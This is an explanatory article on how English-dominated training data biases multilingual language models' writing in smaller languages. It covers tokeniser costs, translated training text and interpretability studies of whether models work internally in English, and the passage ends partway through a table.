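# Majority-language bias in multilingual language models and its effect on minority-language outputs

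## What majority-language bias is and how to recognise it

Majority-language bias is a systematic shift in a language model's writing in one language toward the forms, meanings or norms of another language that dominates its training data, usually English. A model with this bias may build French sentences on English patterns, or explain labour law to a Polish reader as if American law applied in Poland. Models also make random mistakes, especially in languages that are scarce in their training data, but these mistakes don't consistently shift the writing toward any particular language. People often describe both problems as "poor multilingual performance", although they require different evidence and different fixes.

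### How one model comes to write many languages

A large language model is a program that predicts text in tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word may be a single token, while a rarer one may take several. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Software adds one of the more likely tokens to the text, and the model repeats the calculation. A Spanish reply normally stays Spanish because Spanish tokens are the most probable ones after Spanish words. No separate setting controls the output language.

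The probabilities depend on parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the model, which developers set in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs through a very large collection of text and adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. The resulting model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning) and on pairs of answers of which one is better (preference tuning). English makes up a large share of the data in these later stages too. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, describe the datasets for instruction tuning as almost entirely English.

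Multilingual models generally use one set of parameters for all their languages. This sharing often helps smaller languages, because patterns learned from English text also apply to languages that work in a similar way. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer. Where two languages work differently, sharing can produce wrong or odd constructions, which is called negative transfer. Both ideas come from research on second-language learning.

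### Resource tiers, and why "majority" is relative

*The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorted roughly 2,500 languages into six classes by their digital resources, and its ranking is widely used. It counted labelled datasets (collections that people have annotated for a particular task) in two large catalogues, and used the number of Wikipedia pages as a measure of plain text.

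| Class | Name in the ranking | Examples | Share of languages | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Dahalo, Warlpiri, Wallisian | 88.17% | 1.0 billion |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Cherokee, Fijian, Bhojpuri | 8.93% | 1.0 billion |
| 2 | Hopefuls | Zulu, Lao, Irish | 0.76% | 300 million |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Indonesian, Afrikaans, Hebrew | 1.13% | 1.1 billion |
| 4 | Underdogs | Russian, Hungarian, Korean | 0.72% | 1.6 billion |
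| 5 | Winners | English, Spanish, German | 0.28% | 2.5 billion |

Class 0 languages have almost no digital text. Class 3 languages have a strong presence on the web but few labelled datasets, and class 4 languages trail class 5 mainly in labelled data. "High-resource" corresponds roughly to classes 4 and 5, "medium-resource" to class 3, and "low-resource" to classes 0 to 2, though usage varies. The counts are from 2020, and some languages will have changed class since.

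The number of speakers does not determine a language's class. Joshi and colleagues compare two official languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, and the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. According to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English accounts for nearly half of all web addresses, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers remain underrepresented. In this context, a minority language is one with a small share of the training data compared with a dominant language, however many people speak it.

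The same language can therefore be on either side. German is in class 5 but is still a minority language next to English in most models. English is usually the dominant language because of its share of the data, but it can also be the weaker language. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) trained small bilingual models on English and one of 15 other languages, such as Turkish or Japanese, and in many runs added English only later. The structures of the first language then affected how the models handled English grammar. Influence ran in both directions, but the dominant language was affected much less.

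In some models, the majority language is Mandarin. *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers used only English data to make the Chinese model Qwen2 forget certain information. The model then gave most of its answers in Chinese, whatever the language of the question. The bias also occurs within a single language. *Toward Human-Centered AI-Assisted Terminology Work* (2025) describes how models can impose the terms of a dominant regional variety on a variety with fewer resources.

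### Four failures that look alike

When a model has too little data to write a language correctly or carry out a task in it, its failure is a lack of skill. Researchers measure this by comparing scores across languages. Hu, Vulić and Korhonen (2025), in *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models*, pooled 1,364 published scores and separated the effect of the language from the difficulty of the task. Haitian Creole ranked among the ten best-served languages by simple average because it appeared in only one dataset, which was easy. After the correction, it ranked 34th. Even a corrected score measures only how much worse a model does in Haitian Creole than in English, not whether its mistakes resemble English.

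Wrong-language output, which researchers call language confusion, is text in a language other than the one the user requested, including replies that switch midway. Software can detect most of it automatically. On the benchmark in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio et al., 2024), Command R passed a line-by-line language check 99.0% of the time when the prompt was in the desired language, and 74.1% of the time when the prompt was in one language and asked for another. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined points in Qwen3-8B's output where a token from another language was among the candidates. A wrong-language token was the most probable in 57% of cases, but a token from the right language was in the top three 99% of the time, so the right words are usually available to the model. The wrong language is often the dominant one, so the same imbalance may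 be a cause. Wrong-language output still needs to be counted separately from majority-language bias, because an automatic language check will pass a sentence that has German words and English patterns.

That last problem is interference in form, where the text is in the right language, and may be fully grammatical, but follows another language's habits. The term comes from research on translation. Translated text differs statistically from native text, which speakers first wrote in their own language. For example, it may contain more connecting words than usual, even though each one sounds natural. These differences are called translationese, and interference is the part that comes from the source language. Language models can produce similar patterns when they are not translating. *I play of the cello* (Nakai, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a French example. French speakers say *je joue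 du violoncelle* ("I play of the cello"), so *je joue le violoncelle* copies English. Interference can also be a matter of preference. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (2026) reports, from earlier work, that models tend to favour the explicit subject pronouns that Spanish speakers usually drop.

A norm default is the social or legal framework that a model assumes when the user names none. *WildSEEK* (Ceron, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable criterion for identifying an American default. A reply fails if it falls back on US framing, laws, institutions or norms when nothing in the question points to a jurisdiction. About 9% of the evaluated replies failed. All the questions were in English, so this default is not confined to smaller languages, which makes it harder to attribute to language.

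### The direction-of-error test

An error counts as majority-language bias only if it makes the output more like the dominant language and remains after accounting for the quirks that models also show in English.

Research on human learners has long used similar reasoning. Jarvis (2000), in *Methodological rigor in the study of transfer*, argued that researchers disagreed about the influence of a first language partly because they accepted different kinds of evidence. He proposed that they check whether learners with the same first language behave alike, whether learners with different first languages behave differently, and whether what learners do in the new language resembles what they do in their own. He applied this to the English of Finnish-speaking and Swedish-speaking Finns and found that their first language had a subtle but demonstrable influence.

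The nearest equivalent for language models is a benchmark by Nakai and colleagues. They compared the probability a model assigns to a native sentence with the probability it assigns to a literal copy of another language's construction, correcting for sentence length and word frequency. A model that gives the copy the higher probability has made an error, but the cause may be general weakness in the language rather than the influence of English. So they ran a control in Japanese, comparing native sentences with copies of English, German, Swedish, French, Portuguese and Chinese constructions. If the models were just weak in Japanese, all the copies should have been about equally hard to reject, but the models had more trouble rejecting the English ones.

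Their other results fit Jarvis's remaining criteria fairly well. Models trained mainly on English tended to do well or badly on the same sentence pairs (correlations of about 0.76 to 0.84), and their results correlated less with those of models with a stronger focus on other languages (about 0.36 to 0.64). The control covers only Japanese, and the study does not separate the effect of English text in the training data from that of translated text. It also measures probabilities rather than what the models would write unprompted.

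Resemblance to the dominant society can be misleading evidence of bias when that society happens to be typical of all societies, because any vague answer will then resemble it. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, checked for this. They asked four models to rate everyday behaviour for each of 90 societies, and later asked again without naming a society. In three models, the ratings given without a named society were closest to the model's own ratings for the United States, and in the fourth the United States was second closest. The United States was not typical, ranking between 40th and 81st by closeness to the average of the other societies. The ratings given without a named society resembled the models' ratings for the United States more than they resembled Americans' own survey answers,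 to which they were not especially close.

The subtraction matters because machine-written English is also unusual. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a model had half as many pronouns as essays people wrote themselves, and 14% more nouns. A researcher who finds the same heavy use of nouns in a model's Portuguese therefore cannot attribute it to English. Some quirks appear in many languages. According to the summary in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), Juzek compared machine and human news writing in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) and found a verb meaning "emphasize" among the overused words in 24 of the languages.

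Subtraction may remove some of the influence of English data. The Korean study also cites work that traces words such as *delve* to preference tuning. If tuning on English answers changes word choice in other languages, English data contributed to that change. But human writers of English use these words much less often, so the shift is toward a machine style that also appears in the models' English. Excluding this shift makes the test conservative, which seems the better error when the aim is to identify one language's influence on another.

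### Three invented cases

Suppose a clinic asks a model for a short notice in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and its neighbours, and the result lacks a verb, has several wrong tone marks and includes a word that does not exist. None of these faults follows an English pattern, so they show a lack of skill rather than bias. Faults that matched English across many such notices would point to bias. For example, Yoruba nouns take no plural ending, and speakers can often leave out the plural word *àwọn*, so a model that inserted it wherever English has a plural *-s* would be showing bias. A language that a model handles poorly can suffer from both problems at once. When Issam and colleagues introduced English later in training, the models gained less from helpful transfer while the harmful kind persisted.

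A model's German paragraphs about the history of a town can each be fluent and free of mistakes, yet over a thousand of them the frequencies of common words can drift away from native German and toward English habits. For example, the word *auch* ("also") might be too rare. *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) found that frequent use of *auch* is one of the strongest signs of untranslated German, and that models' use of the word shifts toward that of translated text. To apply the test, a researcher would check that the shortfall matches English usage, and then whether the same models also underuse "also" when they write English. If they do not, the drift is bias in form.

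In the last case, someone in Warsaw asks in Polish how long unemployment benefit lasts, without naming a country. The reply, in excellent Polish, explains that each state runs its own programme and that most pay for up to 26 weeks. This is a norm default toward the United States. Subtraction works a little differently here, because the same question in English may well produce the same answer, with the model choosing a country without asking in both languages. The evidence of bias is which country it chooses for the Polish question. A model does not necessarily choose the United States. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, found that when chatbots settled on one country in reply to questions in Chinese, they mostly chose China.

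Any Yoruba speaker would notice that the clinic's notice is broken. The other two failures are harder to notice because the text is fluent. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) tried to collect human judgements of naturalness, but annotators struggled to judge individual texts. The study's measures compare a large collection of a model's texts with native text in the same language. The error is even harder for the reader in Warsaw to spot, because it takes some knowledge of the Polish rules that the question was about.

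## How unequal training data shapes the smaller languages

Language models have little text to learn smaller languages from, and part of that text is machine translation, often from English. The scarcity mostly makes a model less skilled in the language. The translated text can also make its writing resemble the source language, because the model learns that language's patterns as normal Zulu or Greenlandic.

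### How much text each language gets

Few developers of commercial models publish how much of their training data is in each language. *ATLAS*, a large study of multilingual training (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025), cites Meta's figure that only 8% of the tokens used to train its 2024 model Llama 3 were in languages other than English. The non-English share can be much higher in openly documented models. The Swiss developers of Apertus, released in 2025, put it at about 40%, spread over more than 1,000 languages. Larger languages take up much of that 40%, which leaves little for most of the others.

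Public collections of web text show roughly how much raw text is available in each language. The FineWeb collections contain about 18.5 trillion words of English. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (Kunz, 2026) lists the amounts for 24 other languages, including 60 billion words of Indonesian, 1.7 billion of Icelandic, 570 million of Swahili and 72 million of Zulu. There are more than 250,000 English words for every Zulu word. There is about three times as much Icelandic as Swahili, although Swahili has far more speakers. Income explains some of this disparity. The World Bank notes that the languages of low- and middle-income countries are underrepresented online.

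### Reading a small corpus many times

Developers can adjust how much a training program draws on each language, rather than following the proportions of the available text. Usually, the program draws from a language with n tokens in proportion to n^a, where the developers choose a between 0 and 1. Lowering a from 1 to 0 moves the languages from their natural proportions to equal shares.

Suppose there are 900 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of a small language, and the developers train on 901 billion tokens in total. English has 900 times as much text, but with the sampling exponent a set to 0.3, the program draws only 900^0.3, or about 7.7, English tokens for every token of the small language. The small language then makes up 1 in 8.7 training tokens, or 11.5%. That is about 104 billion tokens, but only 1 billion exist, so the program goes through the small corpus about 104 times.

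| Exponent a | Small language's share | Times the program reads the small corpus | Part of the English text it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11% | 1 | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0.85% | 8 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 3.2% | 29 | 97% |
| 0.3 | 11.5% | 104 | 89% |
| 0 | 50% | 451 | 50% |

English loses little at a = 0.3, since the program still reads 89% of the English text. The small language gains less than its new share suggests, because the hundredth reading of a page teaches a model very little. Longpre and colleagues build this into their calculations. Once a program has read a whole corpus, further readings count for less and less:

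effective tokens = U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

U is the number of tokens in the corpus, counted without repeats, D is the number the model trains on, including repeats, and λ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. The effective amount of data cannot exceed U × (1 + 1/λ), however large D becomes. With an illustrative λ of 0.1, ten passes over the corpus would be equivalent to one pass over about seven times as much new text, and 104 passes to about eleven times as much. In the experiments, both Hindi and Swahili showed diminishing returns from repetition.

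Longpre and colleagues trained their multilingual models using a sampling scheme called UniMax, which aims to give each language an equal share but limits how many times a small corpus is repeated. They applied it to the roughly 420 languages of MADLAD-400, another collection of web text, and trained on a trillion tokens. The last column of the table shows the tokens drawn from each language divided by the tokens available.

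| Language | Tokens in MADLAD-400 | Compared with English | UniMax share | Times read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 100% | 5.00% | 0.02 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 25% | 1.42% | 0.02 |
| French | 363 billion | 13% | 1.42% | 0.04 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 4.5% | 1.42% | 0.1 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.28% | 1.42% | 1.8 |
| Swahili | 770 million | 0.03% | 0.72% | 9 |

Rebalancing the training data works well for Hindi, which gets the same share as French with less than two passes through its text. Swahili gets half of Hindi's share, and even that takes nine passes. Yoruba's share is 0.06%. Rebalancing can compensate, up to a point, for a language having less text than English, but it can't supply the topics, writers and styles that the small corpus lacks.

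### The curse of multilinguality

Languages in one model also share a fixed number of parameters, so each added language leaves fewer for the others. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality per language the curse of multilinguality.

Longpre and colleagues set out to measure it. Their study comprises 774 training runs, with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For 120 of the runs they mixed between 4 and 50 languages in equal amounts, and they compared the results with those of models trained on a single language. The measure was loss, which is high when a model predicts unseen text badly. They found that this formula fits the results well:

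L = E + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β

- L is the loss on one particular language.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly.
- K is the number of languages in the training data.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens in the language under test.
- α and β set how quickly the loss falls as the model and the data grow.
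- φ and ψ set how the number of languages changes the need for parameters and for data.
- A and B are constants that scale the two fractions.

The fraction with N is the part of the loss that comes from the model being too small, and the fraction with D is the part that comes from having too little text. Longpre and colleagues estimated φ at 0.11, which is positive, so each added language increases the loss from the model's limited size. They estimated ψ at −0.04, so each added language slightly reduces the loss from limited text, because the model learns something useful from the other languages. Going from 1 language to 50 multiplies the N fraction by 50^0.11, or about 1.54, and the D fraction by 50^−0.04, or about 0.86.

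A developer can make up for this with a larger model. According to the formula, covering four times as many languages equally well takes 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the training text (which implies an α of about 0.45 and a β of about 0.15). Each language then needs 32% less text, which helps small languages because they have little of it. Training computation grows with parameters times text, so it rises 3.8 times. That is only slightly less than the computation needed to train four separate models that each cover a quarter of the languages.

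The curse is mild on these numbers, and it should affect a large model less than a small one. But every language had an equal share of the data in these runs, which is almost never the case in practice. A developer who adds Swahili to an English model has less Swahili text than English text.

For unequal mixtures the same study offers a separate formula, the ATLAS law proper. It leaves out K and replaces D with an effective amount of text:

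D_eff = S(D_t) + Σ τ_i·S(D_i) + τ_other·S(D_other)

D_t is the text in the language itself, each D_i is the text in one of three other languages that often accompany it in training, and D_other is everything else. S is the discount for repeated reading. The weights τ measure how much a token in another language helps compared with a token in the language itself. With a τ of 0.1, ten tokens of French would help Catalan as much as one token of Catalan. A version that counted only the language's own text had an R² of 0.70, meaning that it explained 70% of the variation in loss, and adding the other languages raised R² to 0.98. For mixtures that the formula had not been fitted to, grouping all other languages together raised R² only from 0.64 to 0.66, while giving them separate weights raised it to 0.82. A small language's results therefore depend on which languages accompany it as well as on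 how much text they add.

### Does English text help?

A common defence of English-heavy training is that English improves the other languages too, and there is some evidence for this. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained on an equal mix of that language and a second one. If the single-language model reaches a given loss after d tokens and the mixed model reaches it after T, the transfer score is (2d − T)/d. A score of zero means the mixed model needed exactly twice as many tokens, so the second language made no difference, and a positive score means it helped. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, ahead of French (16), Spanish (13) and, unexpectedly, Hebrew (11). The researchers measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the others from experiments that needed less compute.

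The average score was below zero both for pairs of languages with the same script (−0.23) and for pairs with different scripts (−0.39). A typical partner language therefore slowed learning, while a good one slowed it less or sped it up. Urdu and Pashto had strongly negative scores with every other language. Across all pairs, how much one language helped another was almost unrelated to how much that language helped it in return (a correlation of −0.11), although close relatives such as French and Spanish helped each other about equally. The negative effects were considerably smaller in larger models.

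These scores are also a little unfair to English, because they are based on a single-language model with 42 billion tokens of its own language to learn from, while a developer working on Swahili has 770 million. For such a language, the more realistic choice is between starting from scratch and starting from a model already trained on other languages. In tests on eight languages, starting from the UniMax model gave better results until training reached somewhere between 144 and 283 billion tokens. Reaching the lower number in Swahili would require training on all the Swahili text in MADLAD-400 nearly 190 times.

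That result supports multilingual training more strongly than it supports English dominance. Only 5% of the UniMax model's training text was English. If a model with so little English is such a good starting point, the benefit to Swahili doesn't depend on English making up 90% of the data.

A language can also benefit more from being trained alongside a language other than English. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared two models trained on text that was half Chinese. The rest was nearly all Spanish in one model, with 0.5% Japanese, and nearly all Japanese in the other, with 0.5% Spanish. The model with more Japanese did much better on Chinese, although neither Japanese nor Spanish belongs to the same family as Chinese. The paper attributes this to the large written vocabulary that Chinese and Japanese share. It also calculates how much each language contributes to each of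 the others, averaged over all the combinations of languages it could be added to. English helped several European languages a great deal, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean helped one another. The pattern was nearly identical in models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, both tiny by current standards.

Longpre and colleagues found that a shared script matters more than a shared ancestor in how much training on one language helps a model with another. They think this is mainly because languages with the same script share tokens, so a model can reuse what it has learned about those tokens. English would therefore be most useful to small languages that use the Latin alphabet.

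On balance, a language with little text of its own is probably better off in a model trained on English too than in a model of its own. But all of this evidence is about loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model can get better at predicting Swahili and still give too much probability to Swahili sentences built on English patterns. The bilingual models of Issam and colleagues showed that helpful and harmful transfer don't necessarily increase or decrease together.

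### Why some languages need more tokens

All the data shares above count tokens, and a token holds much less text in some languages than in others. The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, works from a fixed list of pieces. Developers normally build this list before training the model, by starting with single characters and repeatedly joining the two pieces that most often appear side by side in a large sample of text. Frequent words end up as single pieces, and these are mostly English words because the sample is mostly English. *The Nordic token tax* (Silfverström, 2026) gives the example of *meeting*, which is a single token for GPT-6.1, while its Swedish equivalent *mötet* takes two, *mö* and *tet*.

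Silfverström, a co-founder of the software company Klang, sent the same 3,000 sentences to twelve new models from nine developers. All of them charged for 32% to 68% more tokens in Swedish than in English, and Finnish cost up to twice as much as English. Swedish is spoken in a wealthy country and shares the Latin alphabet with English. For other languages, CLEAR, a research coalition that studies how fairly AI treats different languages, found far larger gaps in 2026. One sentence that took 13 tokens in English took 26 in Malayalam, a language of southern India, and 78 in Amharic, the most widely used language of government in Ethiopia. Across 200 languages, token counts differed by a factor of up to 17 in one model, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research.

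Amharic takes about six times as many tokens as English for the same sentence. Since companies charge by the token, Amharic speakers pay about six times as much. They also wait longer for a reply, and the model can take in less of a long document or conversation at once. In training, token counts overstate how much content the smaller language has. A billion tokens of Amharic contain about as much as 170 million tokens of English, so if a developer gives Amharic 1% of the tokens, Amharic makes up well under 1% of the content.

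Newer tokenisers have larger vocabularies and do somewhat better on smaller languages. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) tested seven tokenisers from 2023 and 2024 on 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Amharic needed ten times as many tokens as English in the older tokenisers and 6.8 times as many in the newest commercial one. Indigenous languages of South America needed between 1.6 and 2.7 times as many as English. A vocabulary built from Portuguese text cut the number of tokens for Guarani and Quechua by about 24%, although neither language is related to Portuguese.

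The shortage of text in these languages does not explain the whole gap. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) describes an experiment with about 7,000 tokenisers, each built for one of 97 languages. Even with the same amount of text, the same vocabulary size and comparable content, some languages needed many more tokens than others. The writing system is part of the reason. Computers store text as bytes, and Burmese takes about 3.5 times as many bytes as English for the same content, while Shan, another language of Myanmar, takes nearly four times as many. *Explaining and Mitigating* points out that a model that processes bytes instead of tokens therefore has the same problem. Script can also help a small language. IT之家 reports that Asturian, a language of northern Spain with few speakers and no text in the web archive Common Crawl, is efficient to process because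 it uses the Latin alphabet and resembles Italian and other larger languages.

Models also tend to be less accurate in languages that need more tokens. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, in *The Token Tax*, tested ten models with exam questions in 16 African languages. The more tokens a language needed per word, the fewer questions the models answered correctly, in every model and all five subjects. It is hard to know how much of this the tokeniser causes, because the languages it cuts into many pieces usually also have the least training text. The gap in accuracy between languages was smaller for models that reason at length before answering. Either way, models are less skilled in these languages. Cutting words into small pieces makes a language harder to learn, but it doesn't explain why the mistakes would look English.

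### Machine translation on the web

Translated text offers an explanation for that. A website can publish its pages in fifty languages for almost nothing, while very few people may be writing original pages in the smallest of those languages. Thompson and colleagues (2024), whom Kunz cites, found that machine translation makes up a high share of the text that developers collect from the web, and an even higher share in smaller languages. Kunz expects that share to grow quickly.

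Poor machine translations have accumulated in some small editions of Wikipedia and fill much of the Greenlandic one. Wikipedia matters more as training data for a small language than for English, because it may be one of the few large sources of text in that language and developers regard it as unusually clean. A program collecting training data will treat a machine-translated article as ordinary Greenlandic. The model learns from the article, someone uses the model to write or translate another, and that new article goes into the data for the next model.

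Rebalanced sampling makes this worse. In the earlier example, with an exponent of 0.3, the model trains on every page in the small language about 104 times, including the bad translations. A bad English page is one of billions, and the model trains on it at most once. The loop also distorts measures of how much text a language has, such as the ranking by Joshi and colleagues, because machine-written Wikipedia pages are counted along with those written by speakers. It is unknown how much of a given model's bad Greenlandic comes from this loop, because finding out would require a detailed record of the training data.

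Developers also add translations deliberately, because they may have no other way to get enough text. Doshi and colleagues (2024) found that translations from English improved models of Indian languages. Models they trained on text translated into English, however, became worse at telling grammatical from ungrammatical English. So translation can raise a model's general ability while making it less sensitive to how people write. Kunz cites other experiments in which models that learned to follow instructions from translated examples had a weaker preference for natural, idiomatic language.

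Kunz's own study isolates the effect more carefully. It uses English as the test language because English has good tests and plenty of native text for comparison. The model Gemma 3 translated web pages from 24 languages into English. Kunz trained small models on the translations from one language at a time, using either 100 megabytes or 1 gigabyte of text, and trained others on the same amount of native English.

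No translated collection was as good for training as native text. Kunz measured this by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. With a gigabyte of training text, the model trained on native English had a perplexity of 15.3 on ordinary English web pages, while the best model trained on translations, which were from Swedish, had 21.0. Some of that gap arose because the native model was trained on the same kind of web page used in the test. On travel guides, textbooks and news, the models trained on the best translated collections were only one to two points behind.

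The models also had to choose between a correct sentence and one with a grammatical error. With 100 megabytes of training text, translation made little difference, and the model trained on translations from Swedish did slightly better than the native one. With a gigabyte, all the models trained on translations fell behind the native one. The native model chose correctly in about 75–76% of cases, compared with 74.4% for the Swedish one and 69.0% for the one trained on translations from Javanese. Models tended to do better when the source language's syntax was closer to that of English (a correlation of 0.61). Models trained on better translations tended to have lower perplexity, but not better grammar. This suggests that improvements in machine translation may make translated training text more useful without removing its grammatical faults.

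The source language remained visible in the models, which is the most relevant result for majority-language bias. Koppel and Ordan (2011) had already shown that simple software can tell which language a text was translated from, and they called these varieties "dialects" of translationese. Kunz tested whether a model learns such a dialect. A model trained on translations from one language found translations from another easier to predict when the two source languages had similar syntax. The correlation was weak but in the expected direction, at about −0.25 for the smaller collections and −0.23 for the larger ones. If the same thing happens in the other direction, a model trained on a lot of Zulu translated from English will learn Zulu with English patterns, which would be a bias in the strict sense.

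The experiment doesn't prove this, and the collections differed in more than their source language. The one from Telugu, for example, contained nearly twice as many names of people as a sample of native English, which made it hard for most of the models to predict. Kunz used one translation model, and the trained models had only 125 million parameters. The effect might be weaker or stronger in larger models.

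Translating into English is also easier than translating into a smaller language. Gemma 3 writes English far better than Zulu, so its Zulu translations would have more errors and probably more traces of the original. Kunz therefore treats the English results as close to the best that translated training text can do. Translations also keep the subject matter of the original, so a Zulu corpus made from American web pages would be about American people, places and institutions, however good the Zulu was.

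## Whether models work internally in English

Translated training text is one way for English patterns to get into a model's Zulu or Greenlandic. Another possible cause lies inside the model. In 2023 the Estonian news service ERR News carried the claim that a language model "thinks in English and translates the conversation at the last moment into Estonian". Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, quoted this as a common assumption and set out to test it. The full argument has three steps:

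1. Partway through its computation, a model's internal state can be read as English words, even when the prompt and the answer are in other languages.
2. The model therefore does its computing in English.
3. Its answers therefore carry English meanings and English forms.

Good evidence supports the observation about internal states, at least in models trained mostly on English. The other two steps are inferences, and either could be wrong even if the observation is right.

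### Layers and the logit lens

A model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, between 32 and 80 of them in the Llama-2 models that Meta released in 2023. Each layer calculates a change, using this vector and those of the earlier tokens, and adds it:

new vector = old vector + change calculated by the layer

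Researchers call this running total the residual stream and call its value after a particular layer a hidden state. The model normally converts a hidden state into words only after the last layer. It compares the state with a stored vector for every token in the vocabulary, gives each token a score (a logit), and turns the scores into probabilities.

The vector has the same number of dimensions after every layer, so a researcher can apply this last step early, for example after layer 20 of 32, and see which token would come out if the model stopped there. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced this method, the logit lens, in 2020. The language that tends to come out of the middle layers is called the model's latent language. The lens always returns tokens, whatever the hidden state contains, and it misses any part of the state that doesn't affect the token scores.

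### English words in the middle layers

Wendler and colleagues gave Llama-2 short prompts with only one right answer. One prompt, which contained no English, listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by *fleur* ("flower") and a blank. The logit lens returned nothing sensible in the early layers, then the English word *flower*, and the Chinese word 花 only near the end. To measure this, they chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English equivalents. When the largest model translated into Chinese, almost every token was about equally likely up to layer 40. The English word was more probable than the Chinese word from layer 41 to layer 70, and this reversed in the last ten layers.

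All three sizes of Llama-2 showed this pattern, and so did tests with German, French and Russian answers. It was weaker when the model only had to repeat a word. In the Chinese version of that task, the probability of the right word rose alongside that of the English one. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation is part of the reason. All their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 13% of the Russian ones, and the pattern seemed weaker in languages for which the model had whole-word tokens. Llama-2's training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese.

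Single-word puzzles are artificial, so Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) studied whole sentences in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* They prompted each of four models to write 720 sentences and checked, for each word, whether its English equivalent had appeared in the hidden states. In Mandarin, the English equivalent had appeared for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, a model trained on 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but prepositions, articles and other grammatical words seldom did in Aya and Llama. The figures for Dutch, French and German are harder to interpret, because a word such as *water* in the hidden states could be Dutch or English.

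The latent language isn't always English. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs*, compared three models of the same size as they wrote Japanese:

| Model | Training text | Language in the middle layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 89.7% English, 0.1% Japanese | English |
| Swallow | Llama-2 with further training on 90% Japanese text | English and Japanese |
| LLM-jp | Half English, half Japanese | Mostly Japanese |

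In LLM-jp, the latent language also depended on the language of the answer. Japanese was more probable than English when the model wrote Chinese, and English was more probable when it wrote French. According to *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), models can also solve maths problems best when the reasoning they write out before answering is in a language common in their training text, which for a later LLM-jp model was Japanese. But written reasoning is output, so it isn't direct evidence about hidden states.

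These results support the observation fairly well for models trained mostly on English. They also suggest that English appears because of its share of the training data, and that a different majority language could take its place.

### Changing a hidden state to see what it does

The logit lens shows what a researcher can read from a hidden state, but the model may not use that information. A stronger test is to change the state and see how the output changes.

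Schut and colleagues used activation steering, which adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs. To make a model write about love, for example, a researcher can subtract its hidden state for "hate" from its hidden state for "love" and add the difference. Schut and colleagues made such vectors for 72 words, using sentences in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin. A test counted as a success if the model produced a coherent sentence containing the target word. English vectors generally worked best, even compared with vectors from the language the model was writing in.

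This is the best direct evidence that English-like states affect what a model writes in other languages. But an English vector may work better simply because it contains less noise, since a model trained mostly on English may represent "love" more clearly in English sentences than in Dutch ones.

Activation patching is a related method. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies a hidden state from one run into the other at the same layer, and looks at the result. Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used it on the smallest Llama-2 model, which has 32 layers. One prompt asked for the German word for "book" in Italian, and the other for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the state at the end of the first prompt into the second:

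- Up to layer 11, the model still answered "lemon" in Chinese.
- From about layer 12 to layer 16, it answered "lemon" in Italian.
- In the later layers, it answered "book" in Italian.

The model had therefore determined the output language before the concept. Dumas and colleagues note that another group found the opposite order when models recalled facts, so the order may depend on the task.

### A switch to English before the content

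Qian and Scherrer (2026) extended this method to whole sentences in *Language Defaults Before Content*. They looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, Gemma-3-4B might translate a sentence well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. They took the hidden state at the end of the prompt in the successful run and copied it into the failing run, one layer at a time. They made this change only while the model chose its first output token.

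If the failing run then produced English instead of Chinese, the copied state must have carried information about the language. But it might also have carried the content of the sentence. To separate the two, Qian and Scherrer compared four kinds of donor state:

| Donor | What they put into the failing run |
|---|---|
| Matched | The state from a successful translation of the same sentence |
| Shuffled | The state from a successful translation of a different sentence |
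| Mean | The average state from all the successful translations in that direction |
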